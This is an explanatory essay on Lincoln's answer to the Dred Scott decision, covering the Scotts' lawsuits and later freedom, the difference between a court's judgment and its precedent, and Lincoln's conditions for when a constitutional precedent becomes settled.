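# Lincoln's response to Dred Scott and the distinction between judgment and precedent

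## The Dred Scott decision and why it threatened Lincoln's party

In *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, decided on 6 March 1857, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens of the United States and that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories, the western lands that had not yet become states. Dred Scott, an enslaved man in Missouri, had sued for his freedom and lost. Abraham Lincoln, then a lawyer in Illinois and a rising figure in the new Republican Party, thought the ruling was wrong. He accepted that it settled Scott's own case but denied that it settled what voters, Congress or a president must do about slavery everywhere else. Lawyers still argue over his distinction between a court's judgment in one case and the authority of its reasoning over people who were not part of that case.

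### Scott's journeys and his lawsuits

Scott came to St. Louis around 1830 with Peter Blow's family, and within about three years John Emerson, an army surgeon, had bought him. The army posted Emerson to Rock Island in Illinois, a state whose constitution prohibited slavery, and he took Scott with him. In 1836 they moved to Fort Snelling, on the west bank of the upper Mississippi in what is now Minnesota. The fort stood on land the United States had bought from France. The Missouri Compromise, an 1820 act of Congress, banned slavery in all of that land north of latitude 36°30′ except Missouri. Scott married Harriet Robinson at the fort, and Emerson came to own her too.

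According to the statement of facts that both sides later agreed on for the federal courts, Emerson brought the family back to Missouri in 1838. The Missouri State Archives' *Missouri's Dred Scott Case, 1846-1857* traces a longer route, down to Louisiana and back up to Fort Snelling, which the family left for the last time in May 1840. In both accounts, Scott lived for years where slavery was illegal and then returned to a state where it was legal.

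Emerson died in 1843. On 6 April 1846 Dred and Harriet Scott each petitioned the St. Louis Circuit Court for leave to sue his widow, Irene Emerson. Such suits were routine. A Missouri statute allowed anyone wrongfully held in slavery to sue, and since *Winny v. Whitesides* in 1824 the state's courts had followed a rule known as "once free, always free". Under this rule, a master who took a slave to live on free soil lost his claim, and bringing the slave back to Missouri did not revive it. In *Rachel v. Walker* the Missouri Supreme Court had even freed a woman whom an army officer had kept at Fort Snelling, a case very similar to Scott's.

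The Scotts lost their first trial, in 1847, on a technicality. The witness they called to show that Mrs Emerson had hired them out had only paid the money, and his wife had made the arrangement, so the jury had no admissible proof that Mrs Emerson held them as slaves. A second jury freed them on 12 January 1850, and Mrs Emerson appealed, according to the National Park Service's *Dred Scott Chronology*. The Missouri Supreme Court reversed the verdict on 22 March 1852, according to the State Historical Society of Missouri's *Dred Scott*. Two of the three judges acknowledged their court's earlier rulings but declined to follow them, on the ground that "times now are not as they were".

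Scott then sued in federal court. The new defendant was Mrs Emerson's brother John Sanford (spelled "Sandford" in the official report), who by then claimed to own the family. Federal courts could hear disputes between citizens of different states, so Scott described himself as a citizen of Missouri and Sanford as a citizen of New York. Sanford objected that a man whose African ancestors had come to America as slaves could not be a citizen of Missouri, and that the court therefore lacked jurisdiction, the legal authority to hear the case. The federal Circuit Court rejected the objection, but in May 1854 it told the jury that the law favoured Sanford on the agreed facts, and the jury found that Scott was a slave. Scott took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments twice, and Chief Justice Roger Taney then delivered the opinion.

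In February 1857 President-elect James Buchanan wrote to Justice John Catron about the case. At Catron's urging, he then wrote to Justice Robert Grier, who told him privately how the Court would rule. In his inaugural address on 4 March, two days before the decision, Buchanan referred to the coming ruling and said he hoped everyone would abide by it.

### What the Court held

Taney first asked whether a descendant of enslaved Africans, even a free one, could be a "citizen" as the Constitution uses the word, and he looked for its meaning in the opinions of white Americans at the time of the founding. His evidence came largely from old statutes, such as a Maryland law of 1717 that enslaved free Black people who married whites, and a Massachusetts law of 1705 that had Black people whipped for striking an English person or other Christian. He concluded that the founding generation had regarded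 Black people as "beings of an inferior order" with "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". In Taney's view, no state could make a Black resident a citizen of the United States, even if it had since given him every right of its own citizens. Scott therefore could not sue in a federal court, and neither could any free Black American of the same descent whose right to sue depended on being a citizen.

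Taney could have stopped there, but he went on to ask whether living at Fort Snelling had made Scott free, which brought him to the Missouri Compromise. The Constitution empowers Congress to make "all needful rules and regulations" for the territory of the United States. Taney read this clause as covering only land that the country held or claimed when the Constitution was adopted, which excluded everything later bought from France. He reasoned that Congress could still govern such land, but only as a trustee for all citizens alike and within the constitutional limits that bind it everywhere. One of these is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Taney held that the Constitution protected property in slaves like any other property. A law that stripped a man of his property merely because he had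 brought it into a particular territory could "hardly be dignified with the name of due process of law". Taney therefore concluded that the ban of 1820 was void and that living at Fort Snelling had not freed Scott. He held that living in Illinois had not freed Scott either, because once he was back in Missouri his status depended on Missouri's law.

Seven of the nine justices voted against Scott, but they were less united on the reasons. Justice James Wayne wrote in a short separate opinion that six justices held the Missouri Compromise unconstitutional, John McLean and Benjamin Curtis dissented, and Samuel Nelson, who sided with the majority on a single narrower point, expressed no view on its constitutionality.

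McLean argued that, for the purpose of suing in federal court, a citizen was any free person with a permanent home in a state. Slavery in his view existed only where local law created it, so a master who took a slave beyond the reach of that law lost his claim. He also argued that Congress had governed territories for nearly sixty years before anyone questioned its power to do so, and that the country should by now acquiesce in that reading of the Constitution even if it had begun as a mistake.

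Curtis wrote the more damaging dissent. On citizenship, he pointed out that free Black men were entitled to vote in at least five states when the Constitution came up for ratification, so they were among the people who adopted it. On property, he cited Virginia, which since 1778 had freed any slave an owner imported into the state. The states also guaranteed due process, usually in the same words from Magna Carta, and nobody had thought Virginia was violating its own guarantee. It is hard to see why a similar rule became a deprivation of property when Congress enacted it for a territory.

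Most modern scholars side with the dissenters on the law. In *Lincoln and Judicial Authority*, the law professor Michael Stokes Paulsen (2008) calls both of Taney's main holdings "almost ridiculous" as readings of the Constitution. He thinks, though, that a court might have defended the ruling against Scott by applying Missouri's law to a man who lived in Missouri. He rejects the political scientist Mark Graber's argument that Taney's opinion was a plausible reading of a Constitution whose framers had made real concessions to slavery.

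### Judgment, opinion and precedent

A court's *judgment* is its order disposing of one case between named parties. In *Dred Scott* it was an order that the lower court dismiss the suit. The *opinion* is the court's written reasons, and Taney's fills some fifty-five pages of the official report. Within an opinion, the *holding* is the point of law on which the judgment rests, such as that Scott was not a citizen and so could not bring the suit. A remark that goes beyond what the judgment needs is a *dictum* (plural *dicta*), and by convention it does not bind later courts. A clear example is Taney's remark that Congress could not authorise a territorial government to do what Congress itself was forbidden to do. Scott had not relied on any ban by a territorial legislature, so the Court did not need the remark to decide his case.

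The justices disagreed over whether the discussion of the Missouri Compromise was a dictum as well. Curtis argued that once the majority found that the Circuit Court had no jurisdiction, it had no business examining the rest of the case. McLean said he would treat nothing beyond the question of jurisdiction as authority. Taney's answer was better than its reputation. He replied that a higher court reviewing a federal Circuit Court had the entire record before it and could correct every error it found there. Scott's freedom also bore on jurisdiction, because if living at Fort Snelling had not made him free, he was still a slave, and nobody claimed that a slave could be a citizen. On this account, the ruling on the Missouri Compromise supplied a second, independent reason for the same order, and courts often give more than one reason for a result.

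Paulsen identifies the weak point in Taney's reasoning. Taney had dismissed the claim based on Illinois by applying Missouri's law to a slave who had returned to Missouri. The same answer would seem to dispose of the claim based on Fort Snelling without striking down an act of Congress.

A *precedent* is a past decision that serves as a guide or rule for later cases raising the same question. Judges in Scott's litigation both followed and abandoned precedents. Taney rested the Illinois point on *Strader v. Graham*, an earlier case about slaves whose owner had let them go from Kentucky to Ohio and back. The Missouri Supreme Court abandoned more than 25 years of its own precedents when it ruled against Scott in 1852.

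Officials other than judges also have to decide how much weight a precedent carries. *Judicial supremacy* is the view that the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution binds every other official. Stephen Douglas, the Democratic senator from Illinois and Lincoln's chief rival there, took this view of *Dred Scott*. He declared that whoever resisted the final decision of the highest court "aims a deadly blow to our whole republican system of government". *Departmentalism* is the opposing view that each branch of government interprets the Constitution for itself when it uses its own powers. In *Reply to the Dred Scott Decision*, a speech of June 1857, Lincoln answered Douglas with an example of departmentalism from Douglas's own party. President Andrew Jackson had vetoed a bill to renew the national bank's charter, partly on constitutional grounds, although the Supreme Court had upheld the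 bank. Jackson argued that an officer who swears to support the Constitution swears to support it "as he understands it", and Douglas had applauded him.

### What the ruling did to Republicans and to Douglas

The Republican Party was three years old in 1857, and its central demand was that Congress keep slavery out of the territories. It did not propose to abolish slavery in the states that already had it. If Taney was right, no Republican majority in Congress, however large, could enact the party's main promise. Paulsen describes the ruling as having in effect declared the party's core principles unconstitutional. The ruling also mattered for future states, because a territory that had filled up with slaveholders would very likely apply to join the Union as a slave state.

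The decision changed little in practice at first, because Congress had already repealed the Missouri Compromise's ban on slavery in 1854 by passing Douglas's Kansas-Nebraska Act. Taney's opinion mattered because it stood in the way of restoring the ban.

Douglas had offered *popular sovereignty* in place of the ban. The settlers of each territory would decide whether to allow slavery. He defended the Court's decision, which suited him well as a blow to the Republicans, but Taney's remark about territorial governments made it awkward for him. A territorial legislature got its powers from Congress, so if Congress could not shut slaveholders out, it could not give settlers the power to do so, and they would have to wait until they formed a state. The remark was only a dictum, but it followed so closely from Taney's reasoning about property that a supporter of the ruling could not easily dismiss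 it.

The obvious Republican response was to argue, as Curtis and McLean had, that the Court had never properly decided the territorial question. Lincoln instead described the decision in his speech as declaring that Black people could not sue in federal courts and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, and he argued from there. Disputing whether the Court had decided the territorial question would have helped Republicans little anyway, because six justices had already written that a congressional ban was invalid, and any slaveholder who challenged a new one could expect their votes.

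Accepting the ruling as final would have left the party with little reason to exist. Open defiance was no better, because Douglas was already telling audiences that people who questioned the decision were violently resisting it, and that the dispute would become one between the friends and the enemies of the Constitution. Lincoln claimed to believe in obedience to the courts as much as Douglas did, and "perhaps more". He needed a way to treat *Dred Scott* as wrong and open to reversal without giving everyone license to ignore rulings they disliked. He took more than three months to work out his reply, which he gave in Springfield, Illinois, on 26 June 1857.

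## What a judgment binds, and why Lincoln accepted a wrong one

In his June 1857 reply to Douglas, titled *Speech at Springfield, Illinois* in his collected works, Lincoln answered the charge of violent resistance by asking who had declared Scott free in spite of the decision or defied his master's authority over him. He then distinguished two uses of a judicial decision. The first is "to absolutely determine the case decided". The second is to show the public how courts will decide similar cases later, and lawyers call decisions used this way precedents.

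Lincoln conceded the first use to Douglas entirely and contested only the second. Paulsen sees the concession as tactical. Lincoln often conceded points early to narrow a dispute, and here doing so made it hard for Douglas to portray him as having no respect for courts. But Lincoln also gave a reason for the concession in his First Inaugural Address in March 1861, and it depends on how narrowly a judgment binds.

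### How a judgment works

In the inaugural Lincoln accepted that the Court's constitutional decisions are binding "upon the parties to a suit, as to the object of that suit". This limits both who is bound and the subject matter on which they are bound, and an ordinary debt case shows how both limits work. The law professor Edward Hartnett (1999), in *A Matter of Judgment, Not a Matter of Opinion*, prints a specimen judgment based on the federal courts' own forms, in which Ann Baxter has sued Charles Denver and won. The judgment is a single sentence that gives no reasons and orders that Baxter recover $300,000 from Denver, with interest at 3 per cent and her costs.

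The judgment requires only Denver to pay. If his brother owes Baxter money under an identical contract, she has to sue the brother separately, however certain she is to win. The judgment also doesn't settle any other dispute between Baxter and Denver. It does bind Baxter, who cannot sue Denver again for more on the same claim.

If Denver does not pay, Baxter can obtain a writ of execution, which is an order in the President's name to the federal marshal of the district. Hartnett's sample writ orders the marshal to raise $300,000 from Denver's property and report back to the court within thirty days. The marshal, an officer of the executive branch, collects the money instead of the judge, and he is not entitled to question whether Denver really owed it. Other judgments order a person to do something or to stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court.

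Denver can appeal. A higher court reviews the judgment, not the opinion, so if the trial judge reached the right result for a bad reason, the higher court affirms. Once Denver has run out of appeals, the judgment is final. He cannot start a new suit to prove that he never owed the money, because courts treat the first judgment as conclusive between him and Baxter. Lawyers call this rule *res judicata* ("a matter decided"), and it applies to wrong judgments as well as right ones. If a loser could escape a judgment by showing that the judge had misread the contract, every case would need a second trial to decide whether the first was correct, and the loser of the second could ask for a third. Congress cannot help Denver either. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not compel federal courts to reopen their final judgments.

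### What the Court ordered in Scott's case

Scott sued Sanford for assaulting him, his wife Harriet, and their daughters Eliza and Lizzie. An assault claim was the way to test a person's freedom under Missouri law. Sanford replied that the four were his slaves and that he had only "gently laid his hands" on them, as an owner had a right to do. So the object of the suit, in Lincoln's phrase, was whether four people were free.

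Taney's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court ended with a two-sentence judgment. The Court held that Scott was not a citizen of Missouri in the constitutional sense, so the Circuit Court had no jurisdiction and could give no judgment in the case. It therefore reversed the Circuit Court's judgment for Sanford and directed that court to dismiss the suit. Justice Nelson would have affirmed, leaving the judgment for Sanford in place.

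The judgment required only that the circuit court dismiss the suit. No marshal had to seize Scott or deliver him to Sanford. Scott could not sue again in federal court as a citizen of Missouri, but the order did not declare him a slave. Taney had called the family Sanford's property under Missouri law, but that was part of his reasoning, not the order.

Scott's status still depended on the Missouri courts, where his first suit, against Mrs Emerson, had never ended. The Missouri Supreme Court reversed his victory in 1852 and sent the case back to St. Louis, where the parties agreed to wait for the federal decision. The unfinished state case also helps to explain why Scott could sue again. Paulsen points out that the first suit had a different defendant and apparently never reached a final judgment, so *res judicata* did not bar the second. Taney objected that Scott should have asked the Supreme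 Court to review the Missouri decision directly, although he said the Court would have had to refuse. He saw the federal suit as an attempt to get around that obstacle.

None of this helped Scott. Missouri's highest court had already ruled that he was a slave, and now no federal court would hear him. Lincoln's question about resisting the master's authority described the practical result well enough, but it overstated what the order contained. His promise not to resist was also easy to keep in this case, since the order required nothing of anyone outside the Circuit Court.

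### How the Scotts became free

Dred Scott had been free for exactly a month when Lincoln asked who had declared him free. Sanford died soon after the decision. Both sides in the federal suit had agreed that Dr Emerson sold the Scott family to Sanford, yet it was Emerson's widow who now transferred them. She had moved to Massachusetts and married Calvin Chaffee, an antislavery congressman who apparently had not known that she was fighting a freedom suit. Chaffee was eager to let the family go, but his wife, according to the State Historical Society of Missouri, would transfer them only if she could collect the wages of about $750 they had earned during the case.

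The Chaffees transferred the family to Taylor Blow of St. Louis, whose father had brought Scott to the city. Blow and his relatives had been helping with the lawsuits for years. The transfer was necessary because Missouri required one of its own citizens to perform an emancipation, according to *Dred Scott Free At Last*, a May 1857 news item in the Memphis Appeal. On 26 May, Blow freed all four in the St. Louis Circuit Court before Alexander Hamilton, the judge who had presided over the 1847 and 1850 trials.

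Blow did not defy the Supreme Court by freeing the Scotts. A party who wins a lawsuit can still give up what he won the right to keep, and Missouri let owners free their slaves regardless of Taney's views on Congress's power over the territories. But the Scotts became free because their owner had married a man who thought slavery was wrong, not because they had proved a right to freedom in court.

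### "The evils of a different practice"

Lincoln granted in the inaugural that the Court might decide any given case wrongly. He thought the country should obey the judgment anyway, because its harm would be limited to that one case and the Court might overrule the decision before it became a precedent for others. He thought the country could bear that harm more easily than "the evils of a different practice".

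He did not list those evils in the passage, but we can infer them from Baxter's case. Most people who lose a lawsuit think the court got it wrong. If that excused them from obeying, Denver would keep his money, or the marshal would have to retry the case before collecting it, and Baxter would have spent time and money on a judgment that bound Denver only if he agreed with it. People with little power would lose most from such a practice, including slaves in Missouri. A judgment under the old rule of "once free, always free" helped the person who won it only because a master who thought the rule was wrong still had to let her go.

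The argument looks weaker from the Scotts' side. The one case to which the harm was limited covered four people, two of them girls whom the parties described in 1854 as about fourteen and about seven. They stood to spend the rest of their lives in slavery. A harm that is "limited" in Lincoln's sense reaches few people but can still hurt them badly. The chance of overruling was no comfort to the Scotts either, because overruling a decision changes the rule for later litigants but ordinarily leaves the judgment between the original parties in place. Lincoln was weighing what the country could bear, and the people who would bear most of the harm had no vote.

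According to the Missouri State Archives, the sheriff of St. Louis County had charge of the Scotts from 17 March 1848 to 18 March 1857, hiring them out and holding their wages until the courts decided the case. Most of the delay arose in Missouri, where a crowded court schedule, a fire that stopped business in the city and a cholera outbreak put off the second trial, and Mrs Emerson then appealed. The odds in St. Louis had been poor from the start, despite the favourable precedents. Only one of the twenty-five freedom suits filed there from 1844 to 1846 succeeded. The Scotts remained slaves for 81 days after the Supreme Court ruled, and their wages went to the woman they had first sued. Dred Scott found work as a hotel porter and died of tuberculosis on 17 September 1858, not quite sixteen months after Blow freed him.

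The Scotts remained enslaved for only 81 days after the judgment because of Chaffee. Under another owner, obeying the same judgment could have left the whole family enslaved for years, and Lincoln's reason for accepting it would have been the same. He accepted that consequence. Hartnett quotes him telling an audience in 1858 that even if the Court ruled that a thousand more people were slaves, Republicans would not violently disturb the property rights it had settled.

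But if the error is repeated in a thousand cases, the limited harms add up to a general one, and the first half of Lincoln's comparison no longer holds. His argument therefore needs some way to stop the error from being repeated. If voters and officials also had to treat the Court's reasoning as final, the harm of a wrong judgment would never stay within its own case, and there would be much less reason to accept it. So Lincoln's acceptance of the judgment depends on his freedom to oppose the precedent. His argument also rests on consequences, so a big enough emergency might outweigh it. Paulsen, who thinks Lincoln conceded too much here, believes he abandoned the concession in practice once a judge's order got in his way as president.

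### Hartnett's argument from what courts are for

Hartnett reaches the same distinction without weighing harms. He was answering two law professors who defended judicial supremacy, even for rulings that officials think mistaken. He starts from Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies" but no separate power to pronounce on the law. Judges interpret the Constitution because they sometimes cannot decide a case without doing so.

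Hartnett reads *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) the same way. The case is the classic source of the courts' power to refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute. William Marbury wanted the Supreme Court to issue an order. An act of Congress called for the Court to issue it, but the Constitution forbade it, so the justices had to decide which to follow before they could rule on his request. Hartnett sees the power to interpret as a by-product of the duty to give judgment.

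Much of his evidence comes from court practices that lawyers hardly notice. A federal court can give judgment without an opinion, and the Supreme Court often does. In the three terms before he wrote, it decided 274 cases with an opinion after argument and another 248 summarily, most of them without an opinion. But a federal court cannot issue an opinion without a judgment, which is why federal courts refuse to give legal advice to people who have no live dispute. The first Congress required clerks to keep records of judgments but did not mention opinions. The Supreme Court did not provide for filing its written opinions with its clerk until 1834.

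In the most striking cases, the justices' reasons, taken together, support the opposite result from their votes. *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949) raised a question close to Scott's, whether a citizen of the District of Columbia could sue in federal court as a citizen of a state can. Seven justices thought the District was not a state for this purpose. Six thought that, if it was not a state, Congress could not open the federal courts to its citizens by statute. On those two majority views, the suit had to fail. But the two justices who thought the District was a state and the three who thought Congress could open the courts anyway all voted to let the suit proceed, which made a majority of five. The lower court had to carry out that judgment, but it is hard to see how it could have obeyed the opinions.

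To explain the difference, Hartnett describes telling his seven-year-old daughter to go to bed. He expects her to obey that order. If he adds that it is late and she has school in the morning, he cannot expect her to obey the explanation, because it does not tell her to do anything. He admits that parents can also make a general rule, such as bed by 8:30 on school nights, and expect their children to obey it, but he says that in the American system making such rules is the job of legislatures.

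Justice Wayne saw the Court's job differently. In his *Dred Scott* concurrence he wrote that the constitutional questions in the case had become so divisive that "the peace and harmony of the country" required judges to settle them. Lower courts, too, treat the Supreme Court's opinions as much more than explanations. Hartnett treats their duty to follow precedent as a separate subject, though he suggests that it owes much to higher courts' power to issue orders to them. His claim is about people outside the judiciary, above all Congress and the President.

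Hartnett's best example for Congress is child labour. In 1916 Congress banned from interstate commerce the products of factories that employed children under fourteen. A father whose children worked in a North Carolina cotton mill sued the local federal prosecutor and won an injunction against enforcement. The Supreme Court affirmed it in 1918, holding that factory labour was a matter for the states. Congress left the injunction alone and imposed a 10 per cent tax on the net income of manufacturers who used child labour. The Drexel Furniture Company paid the tax under protest, sued for a refund and won in 1922. Congress did not try to block the refund, but it did not accept the Court's reasoning either, and in 1938 it banned child labour again. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld the new ban and overruled its 1918 decision. Hartnett argues that child labour might still be legal if members of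 Congress had treated the 1918 opinion as an order to them.

Hartnett thinks officials owe the Court's opinions deference and may not simply ignore them. Deference can mean more than a polite hearing. A judge who accepts a jury's verdict need never decide whether she would have reached it herself, and married people often let each other have the last word on things not worth a fight. A member of Congress can defer to the Court in the same way, and often should. Sometimes, though, she will vote for a bill that would be unconstitutional under the Court's reasoning, and Hartnett objects to calling this disobedience. Presidents and legislators have acted on such disagreements many times. He worries that if people call all of that disobedience, they will come to see refusing to obey an actual judgment as equally routine.

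## When a precedent is settled: Lincoln's test of 1857

Lincoln's second use of a decision is as a precedent, which begins as a forecast of how courts will decide similar cases. A slaveholder taking slaves to a western territory in 1857 could learn from *Dred Scott* that the federal courts would protect his claim to them, and the slaves could learn that it was useless to sue. They could draw these conclusions whether or not they thought Taney had read the Constitution correctly.

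Lincoln conceded that the Court's decisions on constitutional questions, "when fully settled", should control the general policy of the country, and that only a constitutional amendment should disturb them. Any resistance beyond that, he added, "would be revolution". If *Dred Scott* was fully settled, Republicans had to give up their main promise or amend the Constitution. An amendment needed the consent of three-quarters of the states, and slavery was legal in almost half of them. So Lincoln had to show that the question was not yet fully settled.

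### The conditions

He started from what he called common sense and the customary understanding of lawyers, which is that precedents carry more or less authority "according to circumstances". He then named the circumstances that would have given *Dred Scott* full authority:

- the judges were unanimous;
- they showed no apparent partisan bias;
- the decision agreed with "legal public expectation";
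- it agreed with the steady practice of the departments (the branches of government) throughout the country's history;
- no part of it rested on assumed historical facts that were untrue.

A decision that lacked some of these could still become settled if the question came before the Court more than once and the Court affirmed and reaffirmed its answer "through a course of years". Paulsen considers this a better theory of precedent than any the Supreme Court has produced.

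### How *Dred Scott* measured up

Lincoln spoke less than four months after the *Dred Scott* decision, and the Court had not returned to the question. He claimed that the decision also failed all the other conditions, but he gave arguments for only some of these claims.

The decision was not unanimous, and Lincoln pointed out that the justices divided differently on different points. Mark Graber (1997), in *Desperately Ducking Slavery*, finds that only three justices explicitly endorsed Taney's reasoning on citizenship. Three others in the majority thought that question was not properly before the Court. Other scholars count five justices behind the citizenship ruling, which would be a bare majority. Taney's ruling on the territories had six votes.

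In the speech, Lincoln offered no evidence of partisan bias, but his test required only that a decision be free of *apparent* bias, and this one appeared partisan. The ruling on the territories matched the Democratic platform of 1856, which called for "non-interference" with slavery there, and President Buchanan, a Democrat, had asked the country to accept the ruling before the justices announced it. In 1858 Lincoln argued that the Court would never have made the decision in that form if the Democrats had not first won elections. Buchanan's private correspondence with the justices would have strengthened the charge. Graber thinks that Grier, a Northerner, joined the majority partly because a Northern vote might make the ruling easier for the North to accept.

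On expectation and practice, Lincoln claimed that all precedent on the points decided was against the decision. This was nearly right about the territories, where Congress had been banning slavery for decades, although President Franklin Pierce's attorney general had called the Missouri Compromise unconstitutional in 1855. The claim was wrong about citizenship, as Graber's evidence shows.

Lincoln gave most of his attention to the decision's false historical claims. Taney had insisted at length that Black people were not among the people who made the Constitution. Lincoln answered with Curtis's dissent, which cited voting evidence from five of the thirteen original states: New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and North Carolina. Curtis concluded that free Black men there had "doubtless" voted on the Constitution's adoption.

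Taney had claimed that no descendant of American slaves could be a citizen. Curtis only had to show that some were, so evidence from five states was enough.

Lincoln's other example concerned public opinion. Taney admitted that the Declaration of Independence's statement that all men are created equal would seem to cover the whole human family if written in 1857. He therefore had to assume that white Americans thought worse of Black people in 1776 than they did in 1857. Lincoln believed that opinion had mostly worsened. New Jersey and North Carolina had since taken the vote from free Black men, and New York had greatly restricted it. Masters could once free their slaves at will, but new laws nearly prohibited it. State constitutions were beginning to deny legislatures the power to abolish slavery.

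Lincoln was wrong when he said that, as far as he knew, no other state had given free Black men the vote since the founding. Graber cites the historian Eric Foner's count of five states with equal suffrage before the Civil War, all in New England. Only two of Curtis's five are in New England, so at least three other states had equal suffrage by then. These were small exceptions to the decline Lincoln described, and they do not support Taney's argument.

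### Was Taney's ruling plausible?

Graber argues that Taney's opinion was well within the mainstream of legal thought before the Civil War. By his count, almost every state court that had ruled on Black citizenship before 1857 had denied it, for reasons like Taney's. The clearest exception was Massachusetts, whose highest court recognised Black people as citizens of the state in an opinion that upheld segregated schools. Four attorneys general had also rejected Black citizenship, including Taney in 1832, as had James Kent's *Commentaries on American Law*, the leading Northern treatise. Lincoln said in his debates with Douglas that he had never especially complained about this part of the ruling, and that he opposed making free Black people citizens of Illinois.

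Graber thinks judges using any of the main modern methods of interpretation could have decided the case either way, and that scholars who blame the result on their rivals' methods avoid a harder problem. The Constitution of 1787 made room for slavery, so a competent judge could read it and reach an evil result. Writing for the History News Network, he says the fault in *Dred Scott* lay in slavery and racism themselves. *Law and Politics Reconsidered* (2009), a review of recent work on slavery and the Constitution, also defends Taney's opinion as a plausible reading.

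Paulsen replies that Taney derived a general right from narrow clauses. The Constitution required free states to return fugitive slaves to their owners. Taney inferred from provisions like this one that owners could take slaves into any territory, and he supported the inference with intentions he attributed to the framers but nobody had enacted. Paulsen thinks Graber repeats these mistakes in modern terms. Paulsen only sketches this reply in a footnote, and it deals mainly with the territories, where Graber concedes that Taney had much less support.

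Graber's evidence on citizenship is also late. The earliest state decision he cites is from 1822, and the earliest attorney general's opinion is from 1821. Taney had said that the Constitution must mean what it meant when the people adopted it, and Curtis's evidence of Black voters comes from that period. If Lincoln was right that the position of free Black people had worsened since then, hostile rulings from the 1830s and 1840s are better evidence of that decline than of their position at the founding.

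Still, Graber's findings matter for Lincoln's test, because two of the test's conditions concern what lawyers expected and what officials had done, whether or not they were right. On citizenship, *Dred Scott* comes close to meeting both. On the territories, it clearly fails the condition about official practice, and Lincoln needed only the territorial question to be open.

### The test at Cooper Union

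Lincoln returned to the subject at Cooper Union in New York on 27 February 1860. Addressing Southerners who said that the Court had settled their right to take slaves into the territories, he granted that it had decided the question for them "in a sort of way". In the text reproduced by the National Constitution Center, he explains that the Court was divided and that the "bare majority" behind the decision did not quite agree on its reasons. He adds that the decision's supporters disagreed about what it meant, and that it rested mainly on "a mistaken statement of fact".

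"Bare majority" was an exaggeration for Taney's ruling on the territories, which had six of the nine votes. But the judges did disagree about the reasons, and such disagreement weakens a precedent without weakening the judgment. When judges support one order for different reasons, the losing party still has to obey it, but people outside the case have less guidance because there may be no single reason that a majority accepted.

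The decision's supporters also disagreed about what it meant. Buchanan had endorsed the most pro-slavery reading in a message to Congress, while Douglas still maintained that settlers could keep slavery out. Lincoln had not included clarity among his conditions in 1857, but it is a sensible addition, since officials cannot follow a rule if even its supporters read it in opposite ways.

Taney mistakenly claimed that the Constitution "distinctly and expressly affirmed" a right to own slaves. Lincoln told his audience to check the text. The original Constitution never uses the word "slave" or "slavery", and where it alludes to slaves it calls them persons. Lincoln called the Court's error an "obvious mistake", according to the introduction to his *Cooper Union Address* published by Utah Valley University.

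This error differed from the one about Black voters, which concerned a historical fact, whether free Black men voted in North Carolina in 1787. Whether the Constitution protects property in slaves is a legal question, and Taney's defenders could say that it did so indirectly, through the clause on fugitives. But Taney had written "distinctly and expressly", and anyone with a copy of the Constitution could see that this was false. The example suited a public speech better than Curtis's because listeners could check it without knowing any state's voting laws.

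### What Lincoln conceded

Lincoln qualified his 1857 concession heavily. If *Dred Scott* had met his conditions, he said, it "might be, perhaps would be, factious, nay, even revolutionary" to refuse to acquiesce in it. "Factious" means quarrelsome in a partisan way, which is a much weaker charge than breaking the law. Lincoln did not say how many reaffirmations a precedent needed, or over how many years. He concluded only that *Dred Scott* had not "yet quite" become settled doctrine.

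Paulsen reads the passage as a "safe harbor", a legal term for a description of conduct that is certainly allowed. On this reading, Lincoln was showing that people may oppose a recent, divided and unrepeated decision, but he was not promising to obey older ones. The reading fits the occasion, since Douglas had accused Lincoln of resisting the courts and Lincoln only had to defend his opposition to *Dred Scott*.

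But the earlier sentence in the speech is harder to explain away, because Lincoln said without any "perhaps" that fully settled decisions should control general policy until the people amend the Constitution. Read literally, this accepts the Court's authority over voters and officials and only delays it until a decision is fully settled. Jackson's bank veto, which Lincoln quoted in the same speech, made a similar exception for questions on which the people and the states had clearly acquiesced.

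Lincoln's stated position in 1857 was that some precedents bind general policy and that Dred Scott did not. Paulsen answers that the words "when fully settled" greatly weaken this concession. They do mean that it would rarely apply, but they do not change what Lincoln said should follow once a decision is settled. Paulsen therefore goes too far when he concludes that Lincoln had already rejected any authority for decisions beyond the case itself.

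Lincoln may never have intended to apply that position to *Dred Scott*. Paulsen finds it nearly inconceivable that he would have accepted the ruling even after several reaffirmations. Lincoln's wording left him room to keep rejecting it. He said reaffirmation could settle decisions "wanting in some" of the conditions, but he described *Dred Scott* as wanting in all of them.

### The Supreme Court's test for overruling

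American courts call their practice of following their own precedents *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by what has been decided. The Supreme Court has its own list of reasons for departing from a precedent, which it applied in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026.

In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces competition and consumer law. Under a 1914 statute a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. The Court had unanimously upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the president did not need to control the FTC because its work was partly like a court's and partly like a legislature's. In 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that the protection was unconstitutional,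 and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*.

Chief Justice John Roberts weighed four factors: the quality of the earlier decision's reasoning, its consistency with the Court's other cases, whether its rule was workable, and whether people had relied on it. He found that all four counted against *Humphrey's*. The 1935 Court had called the FTC's powers "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" when they were executive, and later cases had rejected the premises of that reasoning. Lower courts could not agree on which agencies the rule protected. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the decision in designing independent agencies, but Roberts replied that Congress could not acquire a presidential power just by using it for a long time.

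Lincoln's conditions overlap only partly with these factors. Under both, a badly founded decision is weaker, and the Court has long held that false factual premises reduce a precedent's weight. But Lincoln had no condition about workability or reliance. A reliance factor would have helped slaveholders who moved west after *Dred Scott*. Slaughter's side could have used Lincoln's condition of unanimity, which is not among Roberts's four factors, because the precedent that a divided Court overruled in 2026 was unanimous. Paulsen notes, however, that in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) the Court treated precedents as weaker when narrow majorities had decided them over spirited dissents.

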